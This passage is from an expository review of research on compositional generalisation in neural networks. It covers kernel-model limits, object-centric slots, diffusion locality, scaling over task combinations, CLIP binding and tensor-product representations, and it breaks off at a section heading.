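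That mistake doesn't count against the model, because the three remaining cells fit the rule "blue or a circle or both" equally well. In an example from Lippl and Stachenfeld, the training data do determine the answer. Six items are split into two groups (A, B, C and D, E, F), and the task is to decide whether two items belong to the same group. Someone who knows that A goes with B, and B with C, can infer that A goes with C. But suppose the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are all absent from the training data. The correct answer is yes for the first two and no for the other two. This is the exclusive-or table again, so a kernel model must get at least one wrong.

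The bumps are consistent with this explanation. A pixel should be bright only if both its x and y coordinates match the bump's position, but a model that can only add will also brighten pixels where just one of them matches.

Networks can overcome the limit if training changes their representations. In modular addition, no sum of separate values for the two numbers can pick out the right answer for every pair, yet Yildirim's transformers learned to solve unseen pairs. The theorem therefore applies only to networks that keep their initial similarities.

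### Memorization leak

Kernel models can also go wrong on tasks that addition does solve. On a training pair, the model's answer has a third term, a value for that exact pair:

f(training pair) = f₁(first part) + f₂(second part) + f₁₂(pair).

Training tends to produce many small weights rather than a few large ones, so it puts part of the answer into the third term even when the first two would be enough. A new pair has no third term, so its output lacks that part of the answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

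They worked out its size for the task of adding two numbers, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. Training includes every pair in which at least one number belongs to a chosen set of p numbers that average zero. The model's answers to new pairs are then the right answers multiplied by

pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the share of the representation's strength that belongs to each single part. If S is 0.4, the two parts have 80% of the strength and the pair has 20%. With p = 1, the factor is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the model's answer to 3 + 4 is about 4.7. With p = 4, the factor is 0.89 and the answer is about 6.2. The leak disappears only if the pair has no strength at all, which makes S equal to 0.5.

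Deep networks trained on pairs of handwritten digits or small photographs also gave answers that were too close to zero. As the theory predicts, the leak in a convolutional network was worse when the digits were close together, because the network's local filters then respond to both at once. The deep linear networks that relied partly on private labels had a related problem.

### Shortcut bias

The other failure occurs when one part happens to predict the answer well in the training data. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's example, each input has two features and a context. Each feature indicates category A or B, and the context specifies which feature determines the correct category.

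| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | training |
| B | B | B | B | training |
| A | B | A | B | training |
| B | A | B | A | held out |

An additive model can solve this task, because training includes every pairing of a context with a single feature. But a model can also fit the training data by guessing from the context and memorising the exceptions, since the answer is A two thirds of the time in context 1 and B two thirds of the time in context 2. This shortcut is wrong every time on the held-out row, where the answer in each context is the opposite of the most common one in training.

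The kernel models got either everything or nothing right on the held-out inputs, depending on how strongly their representation encoded pairs compared with single parts. That balance depended on details such as the number of layers. The deep networks scored below chance when the whole row was missing. When training included some of the row's combinations, the shortcut became less reliable and the networks scored above chance.

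### Disentanglement without generalisation

Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to small design choices may explain why studies of disentangled codes disagreed for years. In 2021 and 2022, Montero and colleagues concluded that a model's ability to combine factors in new ways can be largely unrelated to how well it separates them.

Also in 2022, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel tested this in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* with the β-VAE, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers (ten in their experiments) and redraws the picture from them. A setting called β controls a penalty meant to make each number represent a separate factor. They trained the network on 10% of the pictures in dSprites and MPI3D, then used a few labelled examples (500, for instance) to fit a linear model that predicted the factors from these numbers.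 They tested this model on the other 90% of the pictures, which contained only new combinations of factors.

Raising β made the results worse, and in most cases the best value was zero. Networks with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably generalise better either. Reading the factors from a layer just before or after the ten numbers often worked better than reading them from the numbers themselves. A high β also makes the network discard information about the picture, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disentanglement. It does show that the usual way of encouraging disentanglement didn't bring the improvement people expected.

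### A guarantee for object slots

All these failures occur in the layers that use the code, so a designer might do better to constrain those layers. Researchers have done this for pictures of several objects with object-centric networks, which give each object its own vector, called a slot. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) proved that one such design generalises to new combinations of objects under certain conditions.

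The network is an autoencoder, with an encoder that turns a picture into slots and a decoder that redraws the picture. The decoder has to be additive, which means that it draws every slot as a separate picture and adds the pictures together:

picture = φ₁(slot 1) + φ₂(slot 2) + …

If the decoder has learned to draw a red square and a blue triangle correctly, it will also draw them correctly together, because neither drawing depends on the other object's slot.

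But the encoder has never processed a picture of the two together, and it may put the wrong contents into the slots. The researchers therefore added a consistency loss, which works as follows:

1. The encoder turns two training pictures into slots.
2. The training program shuffles slots between them to make a new combination.
3. The decoder draws this combination.
4. The encoder processes the drawing, and the loss penalises any difference between its slots and the shuffled ones.

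The decoder gives the encoder examples of new combinations to train on. The theorem guarantees generalisation if the ordinary reconstruction loss and the consistency loss both reach zero, training covers every possible state of each object, and no pixel depends on more than one object at a time.

The researchers tested these ideas on Slot Attention, a widely used object-centric network, with pictures of two simple shapes on a black background. The table shows R² (1 is perfect) on new combinations. The first results column shows how well the slots match the true objects, and the second shows how well the network redraws the picture. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both.

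| Version | Match with objects | Redrawn picture |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With the consistency loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With a fixed starting point for the slots as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder alone made almost no difference because the encoder still failed. Standard Slot Attention already divides the picture into objects, and its slots matched familiar scenes almost perfectly, but this well-structured representation didn't extend to new combinations either.

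### Overlapping and interacting objects

The condition on pixels excludes most real scenes. Suppose a square of brightness 0.8 stands in front of a circle of brightness 0.5, on a black background. Pixels where they overlap should have a brightness of 0.8, but an additive decoder that draws each shape correctly on its own will give 1.3. As in the exclusive-or table, the values for neither shape and both shapes (0 + 0.8) don't have the same sum as the values for each shape alone (0.8 + 0.5).

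Object-centric networks usually handle overlap with masks. Each slot gets a score for every pixel, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the square's score is 2 and the circle's is 0, the square gets 88% of the pixel. If the circle's score rises to 2, the square's share drops to 50%. Because each slot affects how the decoder draws the others, the decoder isn't additive and the guarantee doesn't apply. Wiedemer and colleagues restored additivity by calculating each mask separately, but they had also removed all pictures with overlapping objects from their data.

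Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, extended the theory to objects that affect each other in limited ways, such as a cylinder reflected in a shiny cube. They assume that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. The decoder may then include products of properties from different slots. A network can learn the strength of these products from familiar combinations and apply it to new ones. It is harder to describe one object hiding another this way, because the image changes abruptly at the front object's edge.

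These guarantees rely on a decoder, but most vision systems have only an encoder. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, argue that this puts them at a disadvantage. A designer can build additivity into a decoder, but can't specify the matching constraint on an encoder in advance, because it depends on the shape of the set of all possible images, including those left out of training. In their experiments, encoders trained from scratch often failed on new combinations and needed large-scale pretraining to improve, while networks with a suitable decoder improved without extra data. The separate encoders for image attributes raised accuracy on new combinations, however, so structure in an encoder can still help without a guarantee.

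### Slots compared with ordinary features

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) made a more realistic comparison in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They started with DINOv2, a pretrained vision model that represents a picture with 256 vectors, one for each patch. They compared these dense features with seven slots that another network had learned to extract from them. A small transformer then answered questions about the picture using either the patch vectors or the slots.

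The researchers defined an object by its combination of properties, such as shape, size and material, and held out 20% of the possible objects. They trained on 80% of the possible objects in the easy condition, 40% in the medium one and 20% in the hard one. The table shows percent accuracy on pictures of held-out objects from CLEVRTex, a dataset of scenes with richly textured solids.

| Reader and features | Easy | Medium | Hard |
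|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, dense | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Two layers, slots | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Five layers, dense | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Five layers, slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

With the small reader, slots were clearly better. With the larger one, dense features did better in the easy condition and the two performed equally well in the hard one. On the other two datasets, slots led by at most 1.6 points with the small reader and 0.4 points with the larger one. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better for harder generalisation, but with the larger reader that advantage is tiny. The case for slots is stronger when resources are limited, because dense features needed more computation and, on one dataset, matched slots only when the larger reader was trained on all 40,000 pictures.

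The number of vectors doesn't explain the slots' advantage, because grouping the patches into seven clusters by a simple method gave much worse results. Extra training might explain some of it, since the slot networks trained on pictures from each dataset, while DINOv2 got no further training.

The architectural bias also didn't match the test. Slots separate objects from one another, but they don't separate an object's shape from its material. The test here held out combinations of properties within a single object, so Wiedemer and colleagues' guarantee for new combinations of objects doesn't apply.

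Even a reader given the true list of properties for every object, instead of a picture, had trouble with new combinations. On CLEVRTex, it got almost everything right in the easy condition, but its accuracy stayed below about 80% in the hard condition, although it was nearly perfect on familiar objects.

### Locality in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, the network calculates how every pixel should change. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) asked when such a model can draw more objects than any training picture contained. The models received the desired object locations as labels. The table shows the largest number of objects that each model could draw correctly at least some of the time.

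| Location labels | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid that marks every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid that marks only one of the objects | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid that marks only one, with locality built in | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The first three models had the same architecture apart from how they received the labels. The one that reached seven objects had learned to work locally, so that the change at each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and labels. In the other two, distant labels affected the result or nearby ones had no effect. Bradley proved that the ideal calculation is local in this sense if and only if each label controls its own region of the picture independently of the rest.

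To test whether locality causes the improvement, Bradley built it into the model that had reached only two objects. With the same labels and training pictures, that model reached nine. The model that used a list also went from three to nine. When trained on single objects, the local model could draw five, whereas the best model without built-in locality could draw only one. The bias therefore replaced some of the data here.

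The difference between the grid and the list resembles the result with bumps. A grid arranges locations as they appear in the picture, while a list gives abstract coordinates that the network has to translate into places. A grid isn't sufficient, though, since the second model also used one and failed.

Locality works in this way only if each label applies to a particular place in the image. A label such as "watercolour" affects every pixel, so any separation would have to exist in the network's internal features. Bradley tested for this in SDXL, a large text-to-image model, by measuring how its activations changed in response to different words. If the features separated the concepts completely, the changes for any two words would be at right angles, with a similarity of 0. The average similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 for words from different categories, such as an animal and an art style, and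 0.41 to 0.47 for words from the same category. Bradley calls this evidence suggestive. Same-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 times different-category similarity inside the network, compared with 1.42 times for the pixels themselves, so the internal features separated the concepts only slightly better than the pixels did, if at all.

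## Flat networks trained on many combinations

Because of locality, Bradley's diffusion model needed fewer kinds of training picture. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) tested the opposite approach, which is to keep the network plain and train it on a wider range of data. It used multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers with no slots, roles or modules.

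### Tasks made from modules

The tasks supply the compositional structure in their experiment. There are M modules, each a table of weights. Each task is a weighted sum of up to K modules, with strengths between 0.5 and 1, and this sum is the first layer of a small network. The perceptron receives an input and a description of the task, and has to reproduce the small network's output.

With one input and one hidden unit, each module is a single number. Suppose module A is 2 and module B is −1. A task that uses A at strength 1 and B at strength 0.5 has the weight 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the answer for an input of 0.4 is 0.6. The perceptron has to output 0.6 even if A and B never occurred together in training. It can't do this by adding one term for the task and another for the input, because the strengths multiply the input.

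There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose 6 from 32. Redhardt and colleagues held out up to 99% of the tasks. Accuracy on these held-out tasks rose with the number of training tasks, and the number needed for an R² above 0.95 grew much more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger perceptrons also did better given enough training tasks, even though a larger network can also memorise more. The same pattern appeared when the task was to choose actions in a grid world with combined goals.

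### How a plain network can represent the rule

Memorising every task would take a network whose size grows exponentially with K. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a perceptron can come within an error ε of the correct answer for every task with a number of neurons of order

1/√ε + M.

The proof builds such a network in three steps:

1. The first layer blends the modules. This is a weighted sum of the strengths, which an ordinary layer computes exactly.
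2. The next layers multiply the blended weights by the inputs, using the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4. For the example above, that is (1.9² − 1.1²)/4 = 0.6.
3. The last layers add up the products and apply the remaining fixed steps.

ReLU units can't square a number exactly, but they can approximate the square with straight pieces. Between 0 and 1, ten pieces keep the error within 0.0025, and doubling the number of pieces cuts the error to a quarter, so the number needed for an error of ε grows as 1/√ε. The dependence on M is mild because one unit can hold a blended weight however many modules contribute to it, so adding modules mainly adds connections.

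The theorem shows that a good solution exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. In many modular networks, training failed to find such a solution, but here it found one that worked on new tasks. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that gradient descent favours simple solutions, and that as the number of tasks grows, the general rule becomes much simpler than memorising each task. They leave a proof as an open problem.

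### What the hidden layers contain

The perceptrons didn't need a neatly structured task description. The researchers supplied the description in several forms and trained linear probes to recover the module strengths, first from the description and then from the third hidden layer. These are the R² values on held-out tasks with 3 of 16 modules.

| Form of the description | Modules read from description | Modules read from hidden layer | Accuracy of answers |
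|---|---|---|---|
| List of strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sentence naming the modules | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A negative R² means the probe did worse than always guessing the average. So in the last row, the modules were not linearly readable from the input, and the network made them linearly readable on its own. Some of the harder forms needed a larger network.

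Networks with poorer readouts also generalised worse. This held even when the description was the plain list of strengths, which was perfectly readable at the input. The networks that failed on new tasks had lost part of that information by the deeper layers, much as the networks that drew bumps lost their two coordinates. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a model which succeeds on nearly all tasks must have a description that determines the modules. This claim is weaker than the one their probes support because it doesn't cover hidden layers or linear readouts.

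A similar correlation appears in four image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Prompts that combined several ingredients, such as a panda, melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt, succeeded more often when a probe could read the ingredients from the model's activations. Differences in readability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success between types of prompt. Some prompts may have ingredients that are harder both to read from the activations and to draw, so the correlation doesn't establish that more readable ingredients cause better pictures.

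### Combinations that don't connect

Training on many tasks isn't enough by itself. The network can't learn a module that never appears in training. Less obviously, the training data can include every module but keep them in separate groups, so that A and B appear only with each other, and C and D only with each other. Accuracy then drops sharply on tasks that mix the groups.

To see why, suppose the task network has one input and two hidden units, and its output is the sum of the two units after ReLU. Three modules have weights A = (2, 0), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, 3) for the two units. Swapping the two numbers within C and within D gives (0, −1) and (3, 0).

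| Task, with an input of 1 | Original modules | C and D swapped |
|---|---|---|
| C + D, in training | (−1, 3), output 3 | (3, −1), output 3 |
| A + C, held out | (1, 0), output 1 | (2, −1), output 2 |

The versions give the same output for C + D on every input, so no amount of training on that pair can show which version is right. Their outputs differ when C is combined with A. Training data therefore need what Redhardt and colleagues call connected support, meaning that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest. No architecture can remove this requirement unless it builds in the missing information.

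Accuracy held up when a few modules were especially common in the training data, but it fell when a few were rare. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than perceptrons, and Redhardt and colleagues accept that built-in preferences matter for data efficiency.

### More images or more combinations

Larger training sets usually contain both more images and more combinations. Uselis and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They gave each of two attributes n values, trained networks on k combinations per value, and tested them on the rest of the n × n grid. The coloured shapes from the beginning, with six of nine combinations in training, are the case n = 3 and k = 2. ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, did badly in this case. For example, its accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by about 78% on unseen combinations.

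Quadrupling the number of images barely helped, and accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations. But the main version of this test used k = 1, where every digit has its own colour. A network that uses only colour can then identify both colour and digit without any training errors, so more images of the same kind couldn't have corrected this. A fairer test used photographs of objects on a robot arm, with k = 2, and more images didn't help there either.

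Training on more combinations improved accuracy. Accuracy rose with k when n was fixed, and with n when k was fixed, even though raising n alone lowers the share of the grid that training covers. A wider range of values seems to make it harder for the network to treat each combination as a separate case. These figures are optimistic because the researchers kept whichever version of each network scored best on the test combinations.

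Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, also found that image generation models trained on many combinations with few pictures of each beat models trained on few combinations with many pictures of each. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) makes a similar argument for language, where diversity means the range of linguistic categories in the training text.

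Recombining attributes is also easier than going beyond the range of a single one. When Sethi and colleagues trained a model to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, it got 97% of the radii within that range right but only 52% of those outside it. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no clear difference. But accuracy outside the range fell below 10% when the radius was given to the model through either of two standard encodings for sequence positions instead of a simple learned linear encoding. So a flat network still has biases, some of which come from its input format.

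### Three phases

Uselis and colleagues also looked at how the vectors changed as coverage increased.

| Combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Network on unseen combinations | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | below 80% | near chance | poor |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | partial |
| Over 75% | 100% | above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8 |

In the first phase, the network relies on features that happen to predict the labels. In the second, its vectors contain both attributes, but the vector for a new combination may be in the wrong place. The vectors come close to linear factorisation only in the third phase, with the directions for different attributes nearly at right angles. ResNet-50 wasn't designed to produce this structure. Greater coverage improved both the structure and the accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much of the accuracy is due to the structure.

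Training must also cover three quarters of all combinations, which is feasible for ten digits in ten colours but not for English adjectives and nouns. Most adjective-noun pairs are absent even from datasets of hundreds of millions of captions.

### Why two combinations per value can be enough

Once the vectors are linearly factored, far fewer combinations will do. Uselis and colleagues prove that two per value are enough, and the coloured shapes show how. Their six training vectors are:

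- red square (3, 2) and red triangle (5, 6)
- blue square (5, 1) and blue circle (6, 3)
- green circle (2, 5) and green triangle (3, 7)

The two blue vectors differ by (1, 2), which is the step from square to circle. The two green ones also differ by (1, 2), here the step from circle to triangle. These steps are the same for every colour, so they give all three missing vectors:

- red circle = red square + (1, 2) = (4, 4)
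- blue triangle = blue circle + (1, 2) = (7, 5)
- green square = green circle − (1, 2) = (1, 3)

The general proof uses the same kind of chain. Each training combination shares a colour with one neighbour and a shape with the other, and the chain forms a ring. Following the ring gives the step between any two colours or any two shapes. If each attribute has n values, the ring contains 2n of the n² combinations. With 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, that is 120 out of 3,600, or about 3%.

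The part vectors are still not unique, but the shift between colours and shapes cancels in every sum as long as the chain is unbroken. Suppose red and blue appear only as squares and circles, while green and yellow appear only as triangles and stars. Each value can still occur in two combinations, but adding (1, 0) to green and yellow and subtracting it from triangle and star changes the vector for the red triangle while leaving all eight training vectors the same. Two combinations per value are therefore enough only if the combinations connect, the same condition that applied to the modules.

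This saving is partly circular, because two combinations per value suffice for vectors that are already factored, but ResNet-50 needed more than three quarters of the combinations before it produced such vectors. Pretraining on other data might supply the structure in advance. Uselis and colleagues tried the two-combination method on frozen vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. On every dataset, the better model reached over 90% accuracy on at least one attribute of unseen combinations, but no model did so on every attribute. CLIP was stronger on colour and DINOv2 on shape.

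### Whether the additive form is necessary

The 2026 theorem by Uselis and colleagues reverses the argument by showing that a system must have linear factorisation, with steps at right angles, if it generalises with the same probabilities from every permitted training set. The proof covers two families of training sets. The first contains every set with just over half of the combinations, and the second contains every set made from one combination plus those that differ from it in a single part.

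The proof depends on the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. If this boundary stays the same whichever combinations are left out, every vector must lie exactly on the edge of the gap. In the earlier example, the colour classifier computes twice the first number minus the second. Both red vectors score 4 and both blue ones score 9, whatever their shape. The shape classifier gives 7 for both squares and 12 for both circles, whatever their colour. The additive form and the right angle follow because each score is exactly independent of the other attribute.

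This result depends largely on the requirement of identical probabilities. If the red circle's vector moves from (4, 4) to (4.1, 4.2), the four vectors are no longer factored, but widest-gap classifiers trained on any three of them still classify the fourth correctly. A designer who cares only about correct answers can therefore accept vectors that are roughly additive.

The other conditions narrow the result further:

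- **Linear classifiers.** If more nonlinear layers follow, the theorem applies only to the last vectors before the final linear step. Earlier layers can use any code.
- **A fixed encoder.** The theorem retrains only the classifiers. Real encoders learn once from one set of data, so it doesn't predict what training will produce.
- **Two values per part.** The tests on pretrained models used attributes with many values, which the proof doesn't cover.

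Those models only partly meet the conditions. Their R² scores were moderate, and the researchers also measured how similar the steps were in direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two steps within one attribute had an average similarity of about 0.54. Steps in different attributes averaged about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. Training seems to move the vectors closer to the predicted geometry, but the models are useful even though they don't reach it.

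### Binding attributes to objects

The theorem covers naming the parts of an input but not the binding problem, which arises when there are several objects. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) studied how CLIP deals with this problem.

CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of one vector per object, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 across three sets of images. Researchers could edit a scene by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. CLIP therefore records which attributes go together. They also trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the objects' attributes, then tested them on objects left out of that training. Probes could usually read the separate attributes from the predicted vectors, but they identified the whole objects from predicted image vectors less than 20% of the time. Other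 prediction methods gave a similar result. CLIP apparently forms its object vectors without a simple rule that carries over to new objects, combining red with square in one way and blue with square in another. This may also explain why its image and text encoders disagree about unfamiliar combinations.

Flat networks can overcome this limitation when training covers enough of the possible objects. The researchers trained pairs of transformers from scratch, each with about 20 million parameters, to match scenes with the objects and attributes in them. With 400 possible objects, the networks reliably identified unseen ones once training included about half of the total. With 2,500 or more possible objects, training on about 30% was enough. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage increased from 30% to 40%.

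Coverage may not be the only reason these networks did better than CLIP. Their training targets were whole objects such as "red square", whereas with a web caption it is often obvious which attribute goes with which object. Most of the scenes were also sequences of symbols, although the researchers report similar findings with pixels.

The networks that succeeded had learned to multiply attribute vectors. When the researchers tried to reproduce the networks' scene vectors with simple formulas, a purely additive formula recovered the attributes but not the objects. Adding products of attribute vectors, multiplied number by number, recovered both. With the vectors from the coloured shapes, red × circle is (4, 3) and blue × square is (4, 0), which add up to (8, 3). Blue × circle and red × square add up to (10, 1), so the two scenes now have different vectors, whereas adding the attributes alone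 gave them the same one. Across about 500 trained networks, those that a product formula fitted better also recognised more unseen objects. A tensor product representation has multiplication built in for this purpose, and an ordinary transformer learned something similar here from varied data.

### When scaling didn't help

Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *COGITAO*. Their networks receive a grid of coloured objects and a list of operations, such as "move up, then rotate", and must output the resulting grid. In the simplest test, the networks train on single operations and some pairs, then have to apply new pairs of the same operations.

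| Network | Familiar sequences | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Transformer adapted to grids and objects | 59.8% | 0.0% |
| Transformer that reuses one layer repeatedly | 81.0% | 0.1% |
| Diffusion language model | 44.9% | 0.0% |

A network gets no credit for a grid with even one wrong cell, but many of the errors went beyond small slips and matched the output for a familiar sequence, as if the new instruction had had no effect.

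Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues tested whether scale helps. Enlarging the networks from 1 to 5 and then 25 million parameters brought no noticeable improvement on new combinations, and neither did training on ten times as many examples. This is strong evidence against relying on size alone. But it doesn't refute Redhardt and colleagues, who increased the number of different tasks and found that size helped only when there were enough tasks. The extra examples in *COGITAO* came from the same experiments, so they added new grids but no new sequences of operations. Nobody seems to have tried widening the range of sequences in the same way. The type of operation may also matter, since the grid transformer got 30 to 51% of new pairs right when all the operations were simple movements.

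The results in the table don't favor built-in structure either. Reusing one layer suits a task with repeated steps, and it greatly improved accuracy on familiar sequences, but almost none of that improvement carried over to new pairs. On grids larger than those in training, however, the adapted transformer scored 77% and the ordinary one 2%. The adapted transformer's position codes suited the larger grids, but nothing in its design specified how to chain two operations.

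### Examples that require composition

Pretrained language models have been trained on an enormous variety of combinations, so they might need only a few more for a new task. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) tested this with Qwen3, a family of open language models. The models were given three pairs of input and output grids and had to write a program that turned each input into its output. The programs used 119 basic functions from a small programming language that the models couldn't use beforehand.

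The researchers trained the models on 450 programs with one function and 100 programs that combined two. It mattered whether those 100 really needed two functions. For instance, mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally has the same effect as a single half turn, so a model can learn that example without learning to combine anything. The three grids can also hide the need for a second function, because a mirroring step has no visible effect if they are all symmetrical.

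The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model solved new two-function tasks in at least one of 64 attempts.

| | Grids chosen to rule out shortcuts | Grids chosen without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that need two functions | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Programs that one function can replace | 0.6% | 0.1% |

All four versions had the same number of examples. As with the digits that each had their own colour, networks don't learn the rule from data that allow a shortcut, however many combinations the data appear to contain.

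Adding good examples also raised success more than using a larger model. With 100 good examples, the success rate was 17.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 25.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. With 250, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 29.6%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the 8-billion-parameter model for correct programs, raised its score by about two points when it had 64 attempts. The gain disappeared at 512 attempts, so the model was only finding solutions in fewer attempts that it could already have found. When the model had trained only on single functions, it still scored 1% or less on combinations of two after reinforcement learning.

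Skill at combining two functions barely extended to three. After 250 two-function examples, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 2.2% of three-function tasks. Ma and Anand conclude that models need separate examples for each number of combined functions. Their models are small by current standards and mostly wrote the program directly, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Stronger models that can work through the functions one at a time may need fewer examples.

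## Symbolic structure found inside ordinary networks and language models

A model that fails to combine three functions may still represent its input compositionally, and the only way to tell is to examine its vectors. McCoy and colleagues did this for ordinary networks with their method DISCOVER, which replaces a network's own vectors with fitted TPRs.

### Replacing the encoder of a list-reversing network

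Their first example is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. It is a GRU, a recurrent network that takes in one letter at a time and updates a single vector. An encoder compresses the list into 64 numbers, and a decoder writes the reversed list from those numbers alone, so they must contain both the letters and their order. DISCOVER works as follows:

1. The researchers guess a set of roles, such as each letter's position counted from the left.
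2. They train a TPR model with a vector of 20 numbers for every letter and every role. For each list, the model multiplies letters by roles, adds up the 20 × 20 tables, and turns the 400 entries into 64 numbers with a linear step. Training brings these as close as possible to the encoder's numbers.
3. They give the fitted vectors to the original decoder, without retraining it, and count how often it writes the whole reversed list correctly.

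The linear step allows for a network that arranges its vectors like a TPR but in stretched or rotated coordinates. The researchers tried five sets of roles on ten copies of the network.

| Roles | Q | M | Z | Correct output from fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | first | second | third | poor |
| From the right | third from last | second from last | last | nearly as good as two-way |
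| Two-way | first, third from last | second, second from last | third, last | at least 99.98% in every copy |
| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, end | worse than two-way |
| No order | present | present | present | poor |

Roles counted from the left fail because they impose the wrong arithmetic. Q is first in both Q M Z and Q S, so replacing it with V would have to change both vectors by the same step:

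Q M Z − Q S + V S = V M Z.

For a network that reverses lists, an item's distance from the end matters more. Q's distance from the end differs between the two lists, so the equation no longer holds.

The GRU's design did not guarantee that any of these formulas would fit. There are 546 pairs of a letter and a two-way position, and sums of their vectors have to account for about 321 million possible lists. The network trained on only 50,000 lists and correctly reversed every new list in its test set. It therefore generalised compositionally without built-in roles, although a random sample that large would have included each letter in nearly every position.

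### Four architectures and three tasks

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with multilayer perceptrons, GRUs and two kinds of transformer. Each network learned to copy lists, reverse them, or interleave letters from the two ends. An ordinary transformer keeps a vector for every letter, so no single vector has to hold the whole list. The team therefore added a "bottleneck" transformer whose decoder can use only the first vector.

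With two-way roles, the fitted vectors gave correct output 97.3% of the time on average for the reversing bottleneck transformer, and more than 99% of the time in the other eleven cases. The networks shared the role–filler form but differed in their roles. Positions from the left generally suited the copying networks and positions from the right generally suited the reversing ones, but neither was enough for most interleaving networks.

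More roles don't always improve the fit. The two-way scheme, with 21 roles, fit better than the neighbour scheme, with 729. But two-way roles can imitate either one-way scheme, so their success doesn't prove that a network keeps track of both ends.

The structure also depended on what the task required. When the networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the input order irrelevant, a TPR that did not encode order fitted reasonably well. For the ordinary transformer, even the best set of roles reached only 87%.

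Built-in structure can influence the choice of roles too. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) showed this with an earlier version of the method, using three kinds of GRU trained to copy lists of digits. For the GRU that read from left to right, two-way roles gave over 99% accuracy, positions from the left gave 87%, and positions from the right gave 11%. The second GRU received a tree for each list, and only roles based on tree positions fitted it well. The third GRU read in both directions. No role scheme fitted it, and it copied only 83% of lists correctly.

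The 2018 study found much less structure in four sentence encoders of the time. On most tests, a TPR that ignored word order reproduced the encoders' behaviour about as well as one with detailed roles. The researchers suggested that the encoders' training tasks might not have required them to represent structure robustly.

### A code that fits but is hard to take apart

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of code in small GRUs. The networks had to repeat lists of up to nine symbols. In networks with 512 or 1,024 hidden units, each position in the list had its own set of directions in the hidden state, and swapping the values along those directions between two lists gave the right output at least 91% of the time. The swap never worked in networks with 48 or 64 units,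 even though these networks repeated at least 95% of the lists correctly.

The small networks encoded each symbol's position by scaling the symbol. Suppose the symbols are digits, and the network multiplies the first by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then adds the results. The list 2, 1, 3 becomes 2.13. A decoder can remove the 2, then read the 1, then the 3, but no weighted sum extracts the 1 directly. Edits based on this explanation worked 83% to 87% of the time.

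This code contradicts the idea that networks store every concept along its own direction, but it still fits the TPR formula, with 1, 0.1 and 0.01 as the role vectors. Exact unbinding is impossible because these vectors aren't linearly independent. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) report a similar result for GRUs and LSTMs, where fitted TPRs gave almost perfect output but linear probes couldn't fully recover some positions. A TPR fit therefore shows that a regular rule describes the vector, but later layers may still have trouble extracting the information in it.

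### Sentences in seven language models

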